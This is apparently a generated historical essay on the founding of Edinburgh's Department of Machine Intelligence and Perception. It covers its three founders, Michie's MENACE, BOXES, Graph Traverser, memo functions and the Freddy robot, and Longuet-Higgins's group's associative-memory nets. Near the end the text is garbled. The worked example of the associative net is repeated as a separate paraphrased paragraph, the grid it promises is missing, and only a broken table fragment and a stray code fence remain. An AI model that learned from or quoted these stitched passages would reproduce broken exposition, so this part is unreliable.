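# The founding of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, 1966

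## How the department was formed: the institutional record, 1963 to 1968

In October 1966 the University of Edinburgh created the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, one of the first university departments in the world devoted to artificial intelligence. Its founders were Donald Michie, who already ran a small research unit in Edinburgh, and the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who came from Cambridge to join him. Each led a research group. The department lasted about five years. After Gregory left in 1970, the university replaced it with the School of Artificial Intelligence, a federation of separate units.

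Artificial intelligence in the mid-1960s was a small field with an unusual method. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, calls it an experimental science whose instrument was the digital computer. A researcher with an idea about how people reason or see would write it as a program, run it, and learn from where it went wrong. Some researchers wanted to build working machines, and others wanted to explain the mind. Howe, who worked in the department and took over Gregory's group in 1970, associates Michie with the first aim and the two Cambridge men with the second. Williams, Galanos and Yang, in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, name only Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, all in the United States, as comparable centres.

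Such work needed public money, which in Britain came mostly from the Science Research Council (SRC), the government body that funded most university science. The SRC judged applications through specialist boards and committees, and artificial intelligence did not fit neatly into any one of them. The preface to *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, the SRC's critical survey of the field from the early 1970s, mentions advice from a computing committee under the Engineering Board and a biology committee under the Science Board.

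### The founders

The three men were the same age, all born in 1923, and none of them had made his career in computing.

Michie won a classics scholarship to Oxford in 1942 but spent the rest of the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he worked in Max Newman's group and talked with Alan Turing about machines that might learn from experience. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Curriculum Vitae* of Michie, he took an Oxford doctorate in mammalian genetics in 1953, moved to Edinburgh as senior lecturer in surgical science in 1958, and became reader, the rank below professor, in 1962. The university's *List of Publications* for him lists a decade of papers on mice, many written with the biologist Anne McLaren, and then several on transplant immunity, before the first items on computing.

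Gregory had served in RAF signals and read philosophy and experimental psychology at Cambridge, where he stayed on to teach. His CV, *Professor Emeritus Richard Langton Gregory*, lists the Special Senses Laboratory, which he designed and where he studied how astronauts would judge speed and distance when landing on the moon. With Jean Wallace he also studied a man who had recovered his sight in middle age after a lifetime of blindness. This work led him to the view that a perception is a kind of hypothesis, in which the brain guesses what is out there from the incomplete evidence the eye supplies. Computers interested him because, if seeing depends more on rules for guessing than on the tissue that carries them out, a machine might follow the same rules.

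Longuet-Higgins had the most to give up. While still an undergraduate he published a landmark paper on the structure of diborane, which had puzzled chemists. He held the chair of theoretical chemistry at Cambridge from 1954 and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1958. The University of Edinburgh's online obituary, *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins*, says many people thought him unlucky not to have won a Nobel Prize. Jon Bushell, the Royal Society's modern records archivist, traces the change of direction to the 1960s, when Longuet-Higgins became interested in how the brain stores and retrieves information. Computers appealed to him as a way to study those processes logically.

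### From Hope Park Square to a department

Michie started a small research group in 1963 in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square, while he was still a reader in surgical science. In January 1965 the university recognised the group as the Experimental Programming Unit and made him its director. The Science Research Council (SRC) published his survey of computing research in British universities the same year, so the council already knew him when he and his new partners applied to it for funding.

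Edinburgh had other computing ventures besides his. Williams records in *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics* that the university also set up a Computer Unit in 1963, under Sidney Michaelson, and split it in 1966 into a Department of Computer Science and a regional computing centre. Bernard Meltzer, meanwhile, was starting a Metamathematics Unit to work on automated reasoning. His subject was clearly artificial intelligence, but the unit stayed outside the new department and joined the others only under the School.

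Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, both fellows of Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, wanted to found a brain research institute. The only detailed account of what happened to the plan is Gregory's interview *Trying to set up a brain unit and moving to Edinburgh*, filmed in June 2006. By his account, Cambridge turned them down because it was already starting two new subjects and could not take on a third. One was ethology, the study of animal behaviour; he could not remember the other. They then tried Brighton, but that failed "for various reasons". In the end Michael Swann, Edinburgh's principal, set them up there alongside Michie.

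Lovell (1964), in *Minute, E.A. Lovell to SZ, 10/11/64*, advised Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, that it was a good time to set up an institute on brain and behaviour of the sort N. S. Sutherland had proposed. Nothing links Sutherland's scheme to the Cambridge one, but the minute makes it less likely that Gregory and Longuet-Higgins failed because nobody saw the value of such an institute.

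Accounts differ a little on who brought the pair north. Howe says Michie persuaded them to join forces with him, while Gregory gave the credit to Swann. According to Bushell, the two were looking for a university that would support their research and settled on Edinburgh after encouraging talks with Michie. These accounts are compatible, since Swann, as principal, could have provided the posts and buildings while Michie did the persuading. They leave open whether the Cambridge men wanted to join Michie's department or wanted their own institute and took what was on offer. Gregory's other recorded interview (Gregory and Thomas, in *Today's Neuroscience, Tomorrow's History*) suggests the latter. He had grown impatient with physiology, which could then explain a good deal about the eye and the nerves but very little about the cortex, and he "naively" hoped that programming computers to see would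 get round this. He also recalled starting the new subject "with people I hardly knew".

That last phrase cannot apply to Longuet-Higgins, a fellow of the same college, and it may overstate how little Gregory knew of Michie. Gregory contributed a paper on seeing machines to the first volume from Michie's annual Machine Intelligence workshops, which began in 1965. Longuet-Higgins and Michie's first joint paper, a "party game" model of biological replication, appeared in *Nature* in 1966. Michie's publication list rightly puts it under biology, since it had no bearing on whether machines could think.

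Of the new department's three groups, only Michie's already existed at Edinburgh. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins named theirs on joining, as the Bionics Research Laboratory and the Theoretical Section respectively. In 1966 Michie had an established unit with staff and a programme of work, while the other two had agreed to join but had not yet moved.

### 1966 or 1967

Howe dates the department's creation to October 1966, but the founders' CVs give 1967. Michie's lists both his personal chair and his role as "Founder and first Chairman" under that year, and Gregory's dates the founding to 1967–70. The University of Edinburgh's online page of portraits, *Images relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence, Computer Science* and cognitive science, also has all three groups in the department from 1967. A Royal Society catalogue entry has Longuet-Higgins in the department from 1968.

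Most of the conflicting dates refer to different events. The university acted in October 1966. Gregory's CV lists the posts he held, and his Cambridge lectureship and college fellowship both run to 1967, so he must have changed jobs that year. Longuet-Higgins gave up his Cambridge chair in the same year, and Bushell also dates both men's move to 1967. The Royal Society's date of 1968 matches the start of the research professorship it gave Longuet-Higgins, so the cataloguer probably mistook the start of that post for his arrival in Edinburgh.

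Michie's CV dates his chairmanship to 1967, which is harder to explain because he did not have to move. The CV gives only years and has entries as late as 2004, and whoever compiled it may have put the chairmanship under the same year as the professorship. Or Michie may have taken the title only once there were three groups to chair. Bushell says he was appointed head of the department in 1966. Most likely, the university created the department in October 1966, with Michie's unit as its only working part, and it became a department of three groups during 1967.

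Howe's date of October 1966 is less firm than the number of histories repeating 1966 might suggest. Both of the short histories by Williams draw openly on Howe and so add little to his authority. Howe was an insider, but he was writing a retrospective that he last revised in 2007. Bushell worked from Longuet-Higgins's papers and gives the same year, though not the month. Publications help only to set a latest possible date. Michie issued research memoranda under the department's name in 1967, so it certainly existed by then. The Centre for Computing History's *Machine Intelligence Volume 2*, a museum catalogue entry, places the editors of the second workshop's proceedings at the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. The workshop met in September 1966, a month before Howe's date, but the address is from the proceedings, which came out in 1968, so it is not evidence that the department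 existed when the workshop met. A minute from the university's governing court would be better evidence than any of these sources.

### Posts, money and teaching

The table shows the department once everyone had arrived. The posts come from the two CVs and the university's obituary of Longuet-Higgins.

| Group | Head | Head's post | In Edinburgh before the department? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental Programming Unit | Donald Michie | Personal Chair of Machine Intelligence, from 1967 | Yes, formally since January 1965 |
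| Bionics Research Laboratory | Richard Gregory | Professor of Bionics | No |
| Theoretical Section | Christopher Longuet-Higgins | SRC senior research fellow, 1967; Royal Society Research Professor, from 1968 | No |

Longuet-Higgins was supported first by the SRC and then by the Royal Society. He could take the Royal Society post with him, as he did when he left Edinburgh in 1974, and he held it until he retired in 1988. He therefore had less reason than either of his colleagues to put up with arrangements he disliked.

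Gregory succeeded Michie as chairman in 1968 and held the post until 1970. Bushell calls Michie the department's "director", but that was his title in the Experimental Programming Unit, and Michie's CV lists him as the department's "Chairman". The title may reflect how much authority came with the job. The university's page of past heads lists a head for each group but none for the department as a whole, which would fit a chairman who handled the administration while three professors ran their own research. Gregory remembered the job as administration, a kind of work he said he had never liked, and he gave it as the reason he never learned to program properly.

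An SRC grant funded the department's founding. Williams and colleagues describe it as large and held by all three founders, and Bushell calls it sizable. Neither gives a figure, and Howe does not mention the grant. The best lead is the British Library's catalogue *Donald Michie Papers*, which lists a file on a research grant for "machine simulation of learning, cognition and perception" and a second file under the same title. These subjects closely match the interests of Michie, Longuet-Higgins and Gregory, so this is probably the joint grant. But the first file sits next to papers from January 1969 and could equally concern a renewal. The sum and conditions of the original award remain unknown. If the SRC paid a single sum to the three men jointly, they had to agree on how to divide it, a major decision for a department with such different aims.

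The department taught only master's and doctoral students. Michie published a paper on postgraduate training in machine intelligence with his colleague J. S. Collins in 1967, and a working party's report on postgraduate courses from October 1968 is among his papers. Howe notes that the department's successor began teaching undergraduates in 1974 to integrate more closely with the rest of the faculty, which implies that the earlier department had stood somewhat apart.

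### Gregory's recollections of the move

The main source for the department's buildings and size is again Gregory's memory, almost forty years later. He told the story of the premises to make fun of Edinburgh, and he seems to have told it before. By his account, the university had found the department a large church that the Church of Scotland no longer used for worship, and the founders had drawn up plans to turn it into a laboratory. Then the church authorities learned that the new tenants meant to build a robot. They could not accept the idea of it walking up the aisle, and they withdrew the offer. Gregory arrived to find no laboratory. Swann then promised him an army building and said that the soldiers would be out in six months, but according to Gregory they never left.

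Some of this has weak documentary support. The catalogue of Michie's papers mentions a file with material on the Forrest Road Drill Hall, and a drill hall is an army building. Williams lists Forrest Hill among the four sites that Edinburgh's informatics staff occupied in 1998. This may well be the same building, which would mean the soldiers eventually left, but neither source connects it with Gregory's story.

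Gregory also said that the department had 60 academics and "lots and lots of money". Sixty is believable as a count of everyone in the department, including researchers on short grants, doctoral students, programmers and technicians, but not as a count of lecturers and professors. When government money revived the field in the 1980s, the successor department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15, which Howe describes as rapid expansion.

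## Michie's group in its published work: programming, learning and the Freddy robot

Michie's group was publishing before it had a department. Doran and Michie (1966) described a general problem-solving program in *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program* and gave their address as the Experimental Programming Unit. The Royal Society published the paper on 18 October, the same month the university created the department. Over the next five years the group worked on game-playing, automatic control, a programming language and a robot.

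Michie thought the group's work on programming, learning and the Freddy robot served one purpose. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he defined the field's goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found", so he was unhappy with the word "artificial". He compared the subject to aerodynamics, which most people connect with aeroplanes although it also applies to birds. On this view, a program is itself a theory, which researchers test by running it.

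The article came from lectures Michie gave in November 1972, when the department no longer existed and robotics was under attack, so he had good reason to stress the science. But he had taken the same view in 1966, when he and Doran insisted that the puzzles their program solved were "not the point of interest" and that what mattered was how widely the method applied. Howe's distinction between Michie the builder of machines and the two Cambridge men who wanted to explain the mind is therefore a little too sharp. Michie also wanted explanations, but of intelligence in general, and he was content to test them by how well a machine performed.

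### The Machine Intelligence workshops

The group was most visible to outsiders through its annual workshop. According to Imperial College London's *The Machine Intelligence series*, the meetings were international from the start, and Michie edited the first 17 volumes that came out of them. The University of Edinburgh's *The Machine Intelligence Series* dates seven of these to between 1967 and 1972. Oliver and Boyd published the first two, and Edinburgh University Press took over from the third.

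The Centre for Computing History lists fourteen chapters in the second volume, from the 1966 workshop, on subjects including automatic theorem-proving, the board game Go-Moku, the analysis of English syntax and a "five-year plan for automatic chess" by I. J. Good, who had worked with Michie at Bletchley Park. Members of Michie's group wrote six of the fourteen. Imperial College London's contents list for *Machine Intelligence Volume 4*, from the 1968 workshop, ends with "Some philosophical problems from the standpoint of artificial intelligence", by John McCarthy of Stanford and Patrick Hayes, which became one of the best-known papers in the field. Bernard Meltzer of the Metamathematics Unit co-edited that volume, so Michie could evidently work with a neighbour who had stayed outside the department.

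The workshops show that Michie could bring leading researchers to Edinburgh, or at least get them to publish there. They are weaker evidence of what those researchers thought of his group's work, much of which appeared in volumes he edited. The two papers on the Graph Traverser and on memo functions are better evidence, since they appeared in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* and in *Nature*. But Michie had a supporter at the Royal Society. The statistician David Kendall, who communicated the Graph Traverser paper, also wrote the preface to the second workshop volume.

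### Learning by trial and error: MENACE and BOXES

Michie's first experiments in machine learning date from 1960, before he had a research group. MENACE, his machine for playing noughts and crosses, consisted of about 300 matchboxes. Each box stood for a position that could arise on the machine's turn and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. To make a move, the operator found the box for the current position and drew a bead at random. After a win the operator added beads of the colours played, and after a loss took them away, so good moves gradually became more likely without anyone building in a strategy.

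BOXES, which Michie and R. A. Chambers described in the second workshop volume, applied the same principle to a control problem. A rigid pole stands hinged to a cart that runs on a short track. At each moment the program must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. It fails when the pole falls over or the cart hits the end of the track. The task is difficult because failure is the only feedback. Hundreds of pushes may come before it, and nothing shows which one caused it.

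The cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn, describe the system at any moment. Michie and Chambers divided the range of each quantity into a few bands, giving 225 combinations, or "boxes". Like a matchbox in MENACE, each box has its own record and selects its own action.

For each push, left or right, the record holds the number of times the program has tried it from that box and how long the system then survived. Suppose that in one run the cart and pole enter a certain box at step 40 and again at step 90, the program pushes left both times, and the pole falls at step 100. The program records survival times of 60 and 10 steps for "left" in that box, an average of 35. If the average for "right" is 50, the program will push right from that box in the next run. After every failure, the program updates in this way the records of all the boxes entered during the run.

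Two refinements keep the method from settling too early. The program gradually gives older results less weight, because they date from when the settings in the other boxes were worse and the pole would have fallen soon whichever push this box specified. It also treats a rarely tried push as if it had done fairly well, so that one unlucky fall does not rule that push out permanently.

The University of New South Wales, in *BOXES*, ranks the program among the first examples of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through reward and failure. The university's own version is simpler and needs fewer trials, so the original evidently learned slowly. One reason is that the boxes share no information, so whatever the program learns about a pole leaning slightly to the left, it has to learn again when the pole leans a little further. According to the University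 of Edinburgh's CV of Michie, the method found robust strategies for the cart and pole and was used early on in industry, for instance in a steel mill. The CV also describes MENACE as an application of the BOXES algorithm. The two do have much in common, but Michie developed MENACE first.

### The Graph Traverser

Some problems call more for looking ahead than for practice, and they are difficult because there are so many possibilities to consider. Doran and Michie gave the example of a program their colleague Rod Burstall had written to design electricity distribution networks. The exact mathematical method became impractical beyond nine or ten stations, while Burstall's program handled sixteen. Its designs were not always the best possible, but they compared well with those of experienced engineers. A method like this, which saves a great deal of work but does not guarantee a perfect answer,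 is called a heuristic.

The Graph Traverser was an attempt at a heuristic program for any problem that consists of getting from a starting state to a goal by permitted moves. The states are the nodes of a graph, and the moves are the lines that join them. The user supplied two procedures. One, "develop", listed every state reachable in one move from a given state. The other, "evaluate", gave a state a score meant to reflect its distance from the goal, with low scores for states that looked close. The program then repeatedly found the lowest-scoring state not yet developed, developed it, scored any new states and stored them.

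Doran and Michie's main test was the eight-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide about in a three-by-three frame with one empty square. A simple score adds up how many squares each tile is from home, ignoring the tiles in its way. Here is a very easy case, with the goal on the right:

```
_ 1 3        1 _ 3        1 2 3
8 2 4        8 2 4        8 _ 4
7 6 5        7 6 5        7 6 5

score 2      score 1      score 0
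```

The first position allows two moves. Sliding the 1 left gives a score of 1 and sliding the 8 up gives a score of 3, so the program develops the position that scores 1. From there it can slide the 2 up, which reaches the goal, or slide the 3 left, which scores 2. It slides the 2 up and finishes. The position with the 8 out of place stays in the store, so the program could have gone back to it if the first line had failed.

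The method can jump back to earlier states, unlike one that simply makes the best-looking move each time. The program continues from whichever state currently looks most promising, and once it reaches the goal, it finds the path by tracing back. If the store fills up first, the program starts again from the most promising state it has found.

How directly the program reached the goal depended on the scoring function. A perfect one would take it straight there, while one that gave every state the same value would leave it to work through all the states in order. Doran and Michie's function for the puzzle added a second element, a penalty for tiles not followed by their proper successor around the edge. Michie later described such functions as a way of "smuggling" human knowledge of a problem in through the back door. He saw nothing wrong in that, but it meant that part of the intelligence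 came from the programmer. The 1966 paper indicated how the program might improve its own scoring, which would have answered the objection, but the program could not yet do so.

The group also measured how well people did. Three groups of about a dozen subjects each tried five eight-puzzles, and the researchers divided the fewest moves needed by the number each person took. Beginners averaged between 30 and 40 per cent. At 35 per cent, a puzzle that needs 22 moves takes about 63. The best subjects passed 70 per cent with practice, and the researchers themselves, who had played a lot, scored between 70 and 90. This was psychology of a sort, and closer to the interests of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins than one would expect from the group's reputation, but it mainly gave Doran and Michie a human standard to compare the program with.

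### Memo functions and POP-2

Programs that search or calculate often repeat the same work. Michie (1968), in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, proposed that they should store the answers. Robin Popplestone, who wrote the routines for this, later explained in *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning* (1998) that Michie began from the mathematical truism that a function is not the same thing as any one way of working it out. The factorial of 5 is 120 whether one multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or looks it up in a table. Michie therefore argued that each function in a computer should have both a "rule part", which calculates, and a "rote part", which looks up, and that the machine should choose between them without the programmer's involvement.

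In the simplest arrangement, every calculation by rule adds an entry to the table. The gain is greatest when a function calls itself. To find the factorial of 5, the usual program finds the factorial of 4 and multiplies it by 5, but it must first find the factorial of 3, and so on down. A memo function stores all these intermediate results in the table. Finding the factorial of 7 later then takes only two multiplications, because the table already contains the factorial of 5. Programmers now call this technique memoisation and use it routinely.

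Michie had a more ambitious aim, as his title suggests. He also allowed for a rule that would modify itself to agree better with the contents of the table, so that a program could begin with stored examples and work towards a general method. That would be learning in a much fuller sense than saving time on repeated sums, but only the simpler time-saving idea lasted. By 1973 Michie was explicit that programs lacked a store of general descriptions, which they could match to new situations by resemblance, instead of exact entries that they had to match point by point. BOXES, with its 225 separate records, has the same limitation.

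Popplestone and Burstall's programming language, POP-2, made such experiments easy. A programmer could turn an ordinary factorial function into a memo function with room for 100 entries by typing a single line, which replaced the old function with the new one under the same name. This was possible because POP-2 treated functions as values that a program could pass around, alter and store much like numbers. The second workshop volume included the POP-2 manual and Popplestone's account of its predecessor, POP-1, which he called "an on-line language".

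On-line access mattered as much as the POP-2 language itself. In the 1960s most programmers handed in their work on cards or tape and came back later for the results. The group's Multi-POP system used time-sharing, in which one computer switches between users so quickly that each can work at a terminal as if alone. A researcher could type a function, test it and correct it in one sitting, which suited a subject that advanced by finding out where programs went wrong. The machine was an Elliott (later ICL) 4130 with 64k words of memory, or under 200 kilobytes, and the department would later quarrel over computer time, among other things. Conversational Software Ltd, founded in 1969, marketed POP-2 commercially. In the same year Michie co-founded a university centre for industrial consultancy and became its first chairman.

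### Freddy

A robot was expensive to build for a group interested in general principles. Michie justified it by arguing that people misjudge which tasks are hard. An amateur can see that grandmaster chess is difficult, but everyone has practised picking things up and putting them together since infancy and has forgotten how much skill it takes.

He illustrated the point with Popplestone's "blind hand" problem. A robot that cannot see or feel can move between two places, "here" and "there". It can also pick up a random object from where it is, or let go of what it is holding. There is at least one object "here", everything "here" is red, and the task is to get a red object "there". The solution is to let go of anything already held, go "here", pick up an object and go "there".

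To derive that plan by formal logic, however, the programmer must tell the machine what each action changes and everything it leaves unchanged, for example that letting go of one object does not move the rest. Michie found that these extra statements made automatic deduction unmanageable even in this toy world. Simulating the world inside the computer avoided the need for formal logic but worked only if the world was simple.

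The group did try simulation, but Ambler (2009) recalls in *Robot memories* that after some early experiments it decided that using the real world would be much easier than simulating it. Pat Ambler worked on the later robots and wrote these notes about forty years after the event, leaving queries over several dates and locations, but her account of the reasoning fits Michie's.

Michie's group completed Freddy Mark 1 in 1969. Harry Barrow and Stephen Salter described it in "Design of Low-cost Equipment for Cognitive Robot Research", in the fifth workshop volume. A television camera supplied a picture of 64 by 64 points, each at one of 16 levels of brightness. The camera pointed down at a mirror set at 45 degrees, which gave it a view across a round platform three feet wide. The robot stayed in place while small wheels beneath it pushed the platform around on three steel balls, and two bumpers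 with switches registered any obstacle. Ambler remembers that Jean Hayes, Michie's partner at the time, called it "the arthritic Lady of Shalott", after Tennyson's heroine who sees the world only in a mirror. The group used the robot to develop a program that could learn to recognise irregular objects from examples.

The name "Freddy" may be older than the robot. Popplestone's chapter in the proceedings of the 1968 workshop is already titled "Freddy in toyland". National Museums Scotland, which has the last Freddy on display, found no official record of the name's origin. It reports that in 2002 Michie derived the name from a long phrase that begins "Friendly Robot for Education" and whose main initials spell "Frederick", but the phrase looks like a joke made up to fit the name.

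Mark 1 could see objects but not handle them. Mark 1.5 went on-line in May 1971, as the department was giving way to the School. It had a hand made of two flat plates that could close on an object, lift it and turn it. The hand hung from a bridge, and the platform beneath it, two metres square, moved as Mark 1's had. Two cameras viewed the platform from above and from the side. By 1973 an improved version could sort a jumbled heap of wooden parts and assemble a toy car and a toy boat in about 16 hours, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)*.

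### Who made Freddy

National Museums Scotland names Michie as the leader of the research team, and his biography credits him with conceiving and directing the project. Gregory, however, said "we built" it, and both accounts have some basis.

Gregory's claim rests largely on Salter, who had been his engineer at Cambridge. Salter co-wrote the paper on Mark 1, and Ambler lists him first among the builders of Mark 1.5, alongside Gregan Crawford and Barrow, with help from Ken Turner. He also kept a connection with Gregory's group at Edinburgh. In 1973 he issued a report called *Arms and the Robot* from the Bionics Research Laboratory, which Gregory had founded but had left by then. So at least one of the main designers of the hardware belonged to Gregory's laboratory, and Gregory, as its head, could reasonably say "we built". This is not evidence that he designed anything himself, and Ambler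 does not include him in a list of fourteen people who developed or used the robots.

The case for Michie is stronger on the robot's purpose and programs. Ambler says the people working with Michie decided to build it, and all the programs for the later Freddys were in POP-2. Michie is listed as an author of a 1973 conference paper about packing and recognising objects, with Ambler, Barrow, Burstall, Popplestone and Turner, but not of the main paper on assembling the car and boat, by Ambler, Barrow, Christopher Brown, Burstall and Popplestone. In his CV, Michie makes the narrower technical claim that memo functions gave the robot the speed it needed. They may well have saved a great deal of repeated calculation, but a robot that took 16 hours over two toys was still very short of computing power.

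Two of the department's groups built Freddy together, and the robot is the clearest case in Michie's published work of the collaboration that the founders had planned. Salter, Barrow and their colleagues collaborated on building it, while Michie and Gregory each remembered it as his own group's work.

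## Gregory's and Longuet-Higgins's groups in their published work: perception and memory

Gregory and Longuet-Higgins both tried to explain minds with the help of computers. Gregory began with the mistakes people make when they look at things, while Longuet-Higgins began with the mathematical problem of how a brain could store a great many memories in the same tissue without mixing them up.

### Gregory on machines that see

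In "Will seeing machines have illusions?", his chapter in the first workshop volume, Gregory argued that such machines would have at least some of our illusions. An eye or a television camera receives only a flat image, which many different objects could produce. For example, a rectangular mat tilted away from the viewer gives the same outline as an upright mat that is narrower at the top. A machine must therefore guess which object it is seeing, as Gregory held that the brain does, using rules such as perspective and knowledge of what objects are usually like. These rules work most of the time, but in an unusual scene they give a wrong answer, and the image contains nothing to correct it. A machine that relied on the same rules should make the same mistakes.

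The argument does not cover every illusion. There is no reason to expect a machine to share errors that come from the nerves or the chemistry of the eye, and a machine with different rules would make different mistakes. Gregory therefore needed evidence that human illusions come from inference.

Some figures seem to change while the image stays the same. A drawing of a wire cube seems to flip, so that the near face becomes the far one. In *Perceptual illusions and brain models*, a paper from his Edinburgh years, Gregory described how the sails of a windmill seem to reverse direction when the viewer cannot tell front from back. The shadow of a slowly turning vane on a screen shows the effect well because it gives no information about depth. Gregory pointed out that the image on the retina is undistorted. The viewer switches between two interpretations of it, only one of which is correct.

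Reversals show that the brain interprets images, but they do not explain why two equal lines can look unequal. To explain this, Gregory drew on the case of Sydney Bradford, who recovered his sight at 52. In the interview with Gregory and Thomas, Gregory recalled testing Bradford on the illusions he used in student classes and finding that they barely affected him. Gregory concluded that such distortions depend on learned knowledge of shapes. But Bradford was only one subject, the tests were put together in about a day, and half a century of blindness could have changed his visual system in other ways. A vision program would have allowed a cleaner test, since an experimenter could run it on the drawings that deceive people, remove the perspective rule and run it again.

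### What the Bionics Research Laboratory produced

Very little of the laboratory's own research between 1967 and 1970 is documented, and no known publication describes such a test. Gregory continued to write about illusions, and his engineer Stephen Salter helped to build Freddy. Williams and colleagues review the highlights of Edinburgh's early work under seven headings, but they mention nothing from the laboratory in Gregory's time except Salter's work on the robot. They based their selection largely on a talk by Alan Bundy, who had belonged to Meltzer's group, so they may have missed something.

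Gregory said the computers were "absolutely not up to it" and he and his colleagues did not know enough about computing. He had a point about the equipment, since Freddy's coarse picture was poorly suited to studying small errors in the apparent length of a line. He thought the department had launched several good careers, but said he "did not benefit from it".

### The hologram as a model of memory

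Longuet-Higgins's Theoretical Section left a much fuller record, most of it about associative memory, in which one item brings back another, as a face brings back a name. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) reprints the main papers. David Willshaw was a doctoral student of Longuet-Higgins, and the two worked with Peter Buneman. They wanted a store in which each element helped hold many memories, so that losing a few elements would not erase any single memory.

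To make a hologram, a photographer lets laser light scattered by an object meet a second beam at a photographic plate, which records how the two interfere. Shining the second beam through the developed plate recreates the light from the object. Every part of the plate holds information about the whole object. One plate can also store many pairs of objects, and light from either object in a pair will recreate an image of the other. P. J. van Heerden and Karl Pribram had suggested that the brain might store memories in a similar way.

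Longuet-Higgins first adapted the idea to signals that vary over time. His "holophone" of 1968 was a bank of tuned filters that, given part of a recorded signal, played back the rest along with a great deal of noise. In theory the ratio of signal to noise equals the length of the cue divided by the combined length of everything recorded. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins simulated a holophone with ten signals of 151 steps each and gave it half of one signal as a cue. The theory predicted a ratio of 0.05, or noise twenty times as strong as the signal, and two runs gave 0.037 and 0.045. The simulation was also slow, needing N³ multiplications for a signal of N steps, or about 3.4 million for one of 151.

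Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) proposed in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, published in *Nature*, to keep the hologram's advantages without the optics. They doubted the brain could split signals into their component frequencies accurately enough, and they wanted to get rid of the noise.

Their first device, the correlograph, used pinholes in black cards. Suppose card A has two holes and card B has three. Light passing through both makes six spots on a screen, and a third card with holes at those six places serves as the record. Shining light back through the record and card B produces 18 rays. Three rays meet at each of the two points of pattern A, while the other twelve land elsewhere and make fainter spots. A detector that ignores anything weaker than three rays therefore recovers A exactly, unless some of the stray rays coincide.

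The threshold solved the problem of noise, but Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, pointed out another difficulty to Longuet-Higgins. In the correlograph, many different pairs of points share one place in the record, and it was hard to see how this could happen in nerve tissue. The group therefore gave each pair of points its own place.

### How the associative net works

The associative net is a grid of input lines running across and output lines running down, with an on-off switch at every crossing. To store a pair of patterns, one activates the lines of both and turns on every switch where two active lines cross. Switches that are already on stay on. To recall the output pattern, one activates the input lines alone. An output line fires if the number of active inputs reaching it through switches that are on equals the total number of active inputs.

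A net with eight inputs and eight outputs can store {1,2,3} with {1,4,6} and {3,5,7} with {2,4,8}. Each pair needs nine switches, but both use the one that joins input 3 to output 4, so 17 are on in total. When the net is given {1,2,3}, outputs 1, 4 and 6 each receive three signals and fire. Outputs 2 and 8 receive only one, from input 3, and do not fire, so recall is exact.

The third pair is {1,2,8} with {2,3,5}. In the grid below, "x" marks a switch turned on by either of the first two pairs, and "o" marks one turned on by the third.

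"Non-Holographic Associative Memory" (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) describes a network that stores pairs of patterns in a grid of switches, one at each crossing of an input line and an output line. Storing a pair turns on the switches where its active input lines cross its active output lines. When an input pattern is presented again, an output line fires only if its switches are on for every active input. For example, a grid with eight input and eight output lines can store inputs 1, 2 and 3 with outputs 1, 4 and 6, and inputs 3, 5 and 7 with outputs 2, 4 and 8, and recall both pairs correctly. If inputs 1, 2 and 8 are then stored with outputs 2, 3 and 5, presenting inputs 1, 2 and 3 also makes output 2 fire by mistake, because the second and third pairs together have turned on all three of the switches it needs.

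count for
{1,2,3}    3 3 2 3 2 3 0 1
```

Output 2 now fires along with 1, 4 and 6, although no one ever stored it with {1,2,3}. Storing the second pair linked it to input 3, storing the third linked it to inputs 1 and 2, and the net does not record which pair created each link. The other two input patterns still retrieve their paired outputs exactly.

The *Nature* paper's own example uses a net of the same size. Its four stored pairs turn on exactly half of the 64 switches, and one recall is also wrong, with {1,2,3} bringing back {3,4,6,7} instead of {4,6,7}.

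### How much the net can hold

Mistakes become more common as the switches fill up, so the first step is to find what fraction of them is on. Take a net with N inputs and N outputs, and let every pattern consist of M lines chosen at random. Each pair needs M² of the N² switches. A given switch therefore escapes one pair with probability 1 − M²/N², and it escapes all of R pairs with that probability multiplied by itself R times. When M is small compared with N, this is very nearly e^(−RM²/N²). If p is the fraction of switches on, then

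1 − p = e^(−RM²/N²).

An output line that ought to stay silent fires only if all M switches between it and the active inputs happen to be on, which has probability p^M. With about N such lines, the expected number of false outputs is N × p^M. Willshaw and his colleagues took the limit of accurate recall to be the point where this number reaches one, which gives

M = log₂N ÷ log₂(1/p).

It takes about M × log₂N bits of information to specify which M of the N output lines belong to a pattern, so R patterns contain R × M × log₂N bits. Using the two formulas to replace R and M, and dividing by the N² switches, leaves

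bits per switch = log₂(1/p) × ln(1/(1 − p)).

This product is greatest when half the switches are on, because the first factor is then 1 and the second is ln 2, which gives about 0.69. It falls to 0.58 when a quarter or three-quarters of the switches are on. These results agree with the published ones, which Willshaw and colleagues calculated in natural units and then converted to bits. An on-off switch can hold at most one bit, so the net stores about 69 per cent as much as an ordinary computer memory of the same size, even though every switch may serve several memories.

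The group checked the first formula by simulating a correlograph, which obeys the same formula with N² replaced by the number of places in the record. With 256 places and patterns of eight points, the formula predicts that one, two and three stored pairs will fill 57, 101 and 135 places. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins counted 59, 101 and 136. Recall was perfect with two pairs and errors began to appear with three, as the theory predicted.

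The figure of 0.69 is a limit for very large nets. In the *Nature* example, four patterns of three lines out of eight amount to about 23 bits, or 0.36 bits per switch. Even for a net with a million lines on each side, the group's more careful calculation gave 0.54. The theory also assumes the patterns are random. Similar memories, such as {1,2,3} and {1,2,8}, share many lines, so they interfere with each other sooner.

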